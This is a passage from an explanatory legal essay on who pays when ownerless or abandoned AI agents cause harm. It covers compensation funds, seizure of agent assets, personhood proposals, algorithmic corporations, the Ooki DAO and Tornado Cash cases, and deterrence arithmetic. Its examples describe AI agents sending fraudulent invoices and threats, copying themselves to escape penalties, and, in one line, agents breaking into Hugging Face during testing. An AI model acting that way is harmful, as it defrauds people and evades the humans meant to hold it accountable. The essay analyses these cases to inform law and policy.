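The fault claim could easily leave the baker with little or nothing. She would get nothing if the court decided that neither the designer nor the host was careless. If she won but couldn't recover €4,000 in legal fees, she would keep only €2,500.

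She would recover the most under strict liability that covers financial loss, but she would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the false invoices. This rule also makes the developer pay for a problem that the designer could have prevented by giving the agent an expiry date. The developer would probably raise its prices, so careful operators would help pay for careless ones.

The fund is the only system in the table that needs neither a solvent defendant nor an operator who prepared in advance. If the hidden operator had defrauded the baker and nobody could find him, the fund could still pay the baker, even though the operator would have posted no bond and the developer could say that its model had done what the operator intended.

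The EU directive allows funds of this kind but does not require them. Member states may use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money, when no one can be held liable or when the liable parties are insolvent or no longer exist. But the provision covers the same kinds of damage as the rest of the directive, so a country that wanted to help the baker would have to go further under its own law.

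Motor insurance offers a model for financing such a fund. EU countries must have a body that compensates victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers. Insurers generally finance it, so the cost falls on insured drivers. If a fund for agents paid out €10 million a year and the cost were split equally across a million registered agents, the charge would be €10 per agent a year, plus administration.

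The difficulty is fraud, because an accident with an unidentified driver is easy to invent. EU law therefore lets countries refuse to pay for property damage by an unidentified vehicle unless the same accident caused someone significant injuries. Invoices from an untraceable agent would be even easier to fake, since a claimant could send them to herself. But a fund for agents that adopted the motor rule would pay the baker nothing.

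## Holding the agent or its assets liable

If the operator is dead or hidden and no company is at fault, the only money left to pay a claim may be the agent's own. The abandoned invoice agent, for example, had £900 in mid-June. Courts have long taken property whose owner they can't find. Some writers want them to go further and treat the agent itself as the defendant.

### Property, legal entities and persons with rights

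Debates about "AI personhood" often mix up three kinds of legal treatment. A court can seize property, such as a ship or a bank balance. It can also recognise a legal entity, such as a company, which can own things, sign contracts and be sued. Recognising a person with rights goes further, because that person's own interests then count.

| Approach | What happens to the invoice agent | What the law has to decide first |
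|---|---|---|
| Action against property | A court takes the £900 | Whether the money came from wrongdoing or is owed to someone |
| Legal entity | The dentist sues "Agent 4471" and collects from whatever it owns | That an agent, or a company built around it, can be a defendant |
| Person with rights | The agent can object to its own deletion | That the agent's interests matter |

The standard example of an action against property is the arrest of a ship. Leibo and colleagues explain that ships can do enormous damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A claimant can therefore ask a court to seize the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo and pay the claimant from the proceeds.

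Leibo and colleagues describe this as personifying the ship, but the procedure doesn't depend on that idea. American courts have traditionally spoken of the ship as the wrongdoer. Britain's House of Lords decided in 1998 that a claim against a ship is a claim against its owners, but courts in both countries can still sell the ship. British magistrates can forfeit money in a bank account if it probably came from crime, without convicting anyone. They could do this to the invoice agent's account without deciding what an agent is.

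A court can seize only property it can reach. A ship must enter a port sooner or later, and an agent that wants pounds must use a bank or payment company. If the agent keeps cryptocurrency in a wallet whose key never leaves a sealed chip, a court can order the money seized but may have no way to move it. Unlike a ship, the agent's software would raise very little if seized, because anyone can download OpenClaw for free.

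### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a status that a community grants for practical reasons, and they set aside whether an agent is conscious or rational. This status is a bundle of obligations, some that the person owes to others and some that others owe to the person. The person also needs a stable address so that people can identify, contact and penalise it.

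Legal persons can have different sets of rights and duties. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, mainly to recognise the local Māori people's relationship with it and their duty to care for it. An agent with no owner needs nearly the opposite set. It might be able to sign contracts and pay damages but have no vote or right to go on running.

Leibo and colleagues suggest making the agent itself answerable whenever nobody can find its owner, because a required human sponsor may die or hide. They have in mind criminals' agents, but also agents that people might come to trust to settle a certain kind of dispute and go on using after the owner dies.

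To be held liable, an agent would need something to lose. In ancient Rome, a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and the owner's liability was limited to the fund. Leibo and colleagues propose a digital version, in which agents must have registered capital or insurance. The capital would resemble the bond an oil company posts, except that the agent could do business with it.

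They also compare the loss of an agent's registration to medieval outlawry. Businesses would refuse to deal with the agent, and the law might even let others seize its assets. But if a fraudster had copied an honest agent's identifier, the law could end up letting people seize the honest agent's assets instead.

An agent could avoid all of these penalties by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as dishonest directors abandon an indebted company and start another. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording which agent created which and restricting the descendants of a penalised agent, but this works only if the copy registers honestly.

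Making the agent a legal person adds little when its operator is hidden, because English courts already let people sue "persons unknown". In 2022 a judge allowed a fraud victim to serve court papers by sending a digital token to the suspects' cryptocurrency wallets. The dentist could sue the man with the false name in the same way. If the agent was abandoned, though, no unknown person sent the invoices, so she would have to sue the web designer's estate or the agent.

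### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues would give the dentist a company to sue. Their algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Humans own it and AI systems run it. If the web designer had set up her business this way, it would have worked as follows:

1. **She registers the company.** A public register records her as the owner and lists the company's public key.
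2. **She gives the master key to the managing agent.** Anything signed with this key is legally the company's act.
3. **The agent delegates.** It can give other agents tokens with narrower powers. One token might allow purchases of up to £100, and another might only allow its holder to read website logs.
4. **Customers check the signature.** If an agent tries to exceed its token's limits, the check fails, like a card payment over the limit.
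5. **A victim works backwards.** Investigators trace the token to the master key, the company and its owner.

Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, the company can't escape liability by blaming one of its agents. The agents have no separate legal identity, so the company is responsible for whatever they do with a valid signature, even if the managing agent gave the master key to a dishonest agent.

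However, the law would not attribute unsigned acts to the company. So the invoice agent could sign its honest repairs and send the threats unsigned. The dentist would then have to prove that the same agent did both, perhaps by showing that the invoice listed the company's account for payment.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so owners would usually lose no more than they invested. But a court could make owners pay personally if they gave the company far too little money, mixed its funds with their own, ordered the wrongdoing, or were careless in creating the agent.

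They also expect the company's assets to influence the agents that run it. An agent needs money for computing power, whatever its goal is. If the company has to pay damages, the agent can do less towards that goal. A capable agent should therefore avoid causing harm and give its keys only to agents that share its aims. Companies whose agents choose badly would lose their money and fail, leaving the better-run companies in business.

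An agent that never joins is a much harder case. Arbel and colleagues predict that it would struggle to buy computing power because sellers would prefer customers they could sue. But bulletproof hosts already choose customers they know nothing about, and an agent running on hijacked machines doesn't need to buy any. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to require registration, but the man with the false name could simply not register.

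The scheme works better if the owner dies, although Arbel and colleagues mention death only as one reason holding humans liable is not enough. An ordinary company outlives its shareholders, and its shares pass to their heirs. If the same rule applied here, the web designer's family would own the company without knowing it. The dentist could sue the company, win by default if nobody replied, and collect from its bank account. But the agent would still have the master key and could keep sending invoices until the family found out and closed the company.

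### A lawsuit served through a chat box

Courts have not yet had to decide whether an AI agent can be a defendant, but one has decided a similar question about a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group with no leaders that makes decisions by voting with tokens on a blockchain. In August 2021 the company bZeroX handed its cryptocurrency trading platform to a group later named Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that bZeroX's founders did this to escape the law, and sued the DAO on 22 September 2022.

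Ooki DAO had no address or public representative, so the CFTC sent its papers through the help chat box on the group's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The judge approved this method on 3 October (Orrick, 2022). After learning that the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, held voting tokens, he ordered the CFTC on 12 December to serve them too.

Four cryptocurrency groups and investors objected that Ooki DAO was a technology, and that suing it was like suing the internet. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (20 December 2022), because the token holders controlled keys that could change the software, suspend trading and move customers' funds. The CFTC was therefore suing a group of people for how they used those keys. According to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on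 a DAO* (2022), the judge also relied on the flurry of forum discussion that followed as evidence that the group knew about the case.

Nobody came to court to defend Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who did might have been admitting membership and risking personal liability. On 8 June 2023 the US District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment. Its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. The order imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and banned further violations.

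The judge also ordered the website's removal, and thought this might be the only way to make the ban effective. The order extended to companies that hosted the site or registered its domain name (CFTC, 2023). A separate settlement had already made the founders liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations.

The judgment is a weak precedent because the judge assumed that the CFTC's allegations were true and nobody challenged them. Claimants in other cases have sued members. In March 2023, before the default judgment, another California court let theft victims argue that holders of the same DAO's tokens were partners who shared its debts. In November 2024, a third judge let a similar claim proceed against investors in Lido DAO.

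These cases help little with an agent that has no members. A court could send papers to the invoice agent's mailbox, and the agent might reply, but neither would show that any human knew about the claim. The order against the website is a more useful model, because a host can obey such an order even if the defendant never appears.

### Software that nobody can own

The Tornado Cash case tested whether a government can act against software that nobody controls. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, including its website and cryptocurrency addresses, which barred Americans from dealing with it. According to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024), the Treasury's powers covered only "property", and six users sued, arguing that unchangeable smart contracts were not property.

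The challengers to OFAC's sanctions on Tornado Cash lost at first. The trial judge found that Tornado Cash was an entity and that its DAO had an interest in the smart contracts because they earned it revenue, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. The Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed this ruling on 26 November 2024, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues report in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*.

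The court reasoned that property must be ownable. More than 1,000 volunteers had taken part in a ceremony that permanently removed anyone's ability to change or delete the contracts. In a passage White reproduces, the court added that nobody could exclude others from using the contracts, and that even the North Korean hackers targeted by the sanctions could still withdraw their money. The Treasury's own definition of property didn't help its case, because according to Notice & Comment, everything the definition listed was something a person could own.

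The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025, and in April the trial court declared them unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them. In August 2025 a jury still convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the two more serious charges.

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* would probably not protect an AI agent from sanctions. Somebody owns the chip that an agent runs on and can switch it off. A person could also own the money in its wallet, even if nobody has the key. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* suggests that smart contracts that developers can upgrade may still be open to sanctions. A programmer who wanted to protect an agent's software from sanctions would therefore have to give up the ability to repair it.

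### Companies without members

An ownerless agent may be able to control a company without any new law. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that American law already allows this. Someone forms a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that makes the company follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. The company can still own property and sign contracts, so in practice the program can too.

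Many states, however, dissolve a company after 90 days without a member. Bayern thought that a careful operating agreement might avoid this, or that two companies could each become the other's only member. Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that legislators never intended such a result and that courts would find ways to prevent it. Bayern answered in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that such objections describe what critics want the law to be rather than what the statutes say.

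Lynn LoPucki accepted that companies run by AI were possible but thought them dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that they would be useful mainly for crime and could move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. He wanted to ban them. Arbel and colleagues reply that such companies would help prevent crime if the law required human owners and made registration a condition of doing business.

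No court appears to have settled the disagreement between Bayern and Scherer. Scherer's prediction seems the safer one when an agent has defrauded people, because a judge would have good reason to read the statute against the agent. Running a company without humans would also be harder in Britain, where every company needs at least one human director, and directors have had to verify their identity since November 2025.

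A memberless company might even help the dentist, because it would have a registered name, an address for court papers and property of its own, while an unregistered agent may have none of these. LoPucki's concern is strongest when the company has moved its money somewhere that won't enforce a British judgment.

### Would the threat of losing money deter an agent?

Taking an agent's money can deter it from causing harm only if four things are true.

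**The agent has assets.** A self-funding agent does, but MJ Rathbun apparently earned nothing, and an agent on hijacked machines may not need money.

Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need to feel fear or desire to protect its assets, because an agent with any long-term goal will need money later. An agent with a short task may have no such need. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to solve test problems and had no savings to protect.

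A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent understands it. In an online simulation built by Arbel and colleagues, language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties described to them change. In real life, an agent may mistake a frozen account for a technical fault and open another.

**The penalty must reach the right agent.** If a copy with its own wallet sends the invoices, fining the original may not affect the copy's decisions.

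Even if all four are true, the expected penalty has to exceed the expected gain:

p × A > g

Here p is the chance that a false invoice leads a court to empty the agent's account, A is the account balance, and g is the average gain per invoice. Suppose one recipient in 100 pays the £480, so g is £4.80, and the agent spends its takings as they arrive, so A stays at £900. For the expected loss to exceed the gain, p must be more than 0.53%, or about one invoice in 188. At ten invoices a day, a court would have to empty the account about every 19 days. A larger fine wouldn't help, because the agent can't lose more than it has.

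If the agent had to keep £9,000 on deposit, one seizure about every six months would be enough of a deterrent. A compulsory deposit would therefore help to deter as well as compensate, but it would exclude many honest small businesses.

Seizing the money is worthwhile even if it deters nothing and the agent doesn't understand what happened. The victims get some of their money back, and the abandoned agent, which spends more than it honestly earns, soon can't pay for its server.

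### Escape from blame, and laws against AI personhood

Making agents liable could let humans avoid blame. Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, calls this "responsibility laundering" in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. He argues that an agent can produce an apology but can't truly make amends or bear a punishment. He would require a publicly named human to authorise each agent, define what it may do, and remain answerable even if the agent exceeds those limits. That person would also have an absolute right to switch the agent off.

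The concern is most serious when limited liability protects the owner. Suppose the man behind the hidden invoice agent put it in an A-corp with £500 and withdrew its earnings every week. Victims who had lost £70,000 could collect £500 from the company and would have to persuade a court to make him pay the rest. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be quick to do this. A simpler rule would let victims collect from the agent's assets in addition to any claim against a human, so that nobody could escape liability by setting up a company.

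Schiavi's proposal also has a gap, because the named person can die. The web designer would have been an ideal choice in January, but by June nobody would have been using her right to switch the agent off.

Some American states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. An A-corp might still be lawful there, since the legal person would be the company and not the AI, though a court could regard it as a way around the ban. The bans should not affect actions against property, since Utah's law also denies personhood to inanimate objects and police there can still seize a car.
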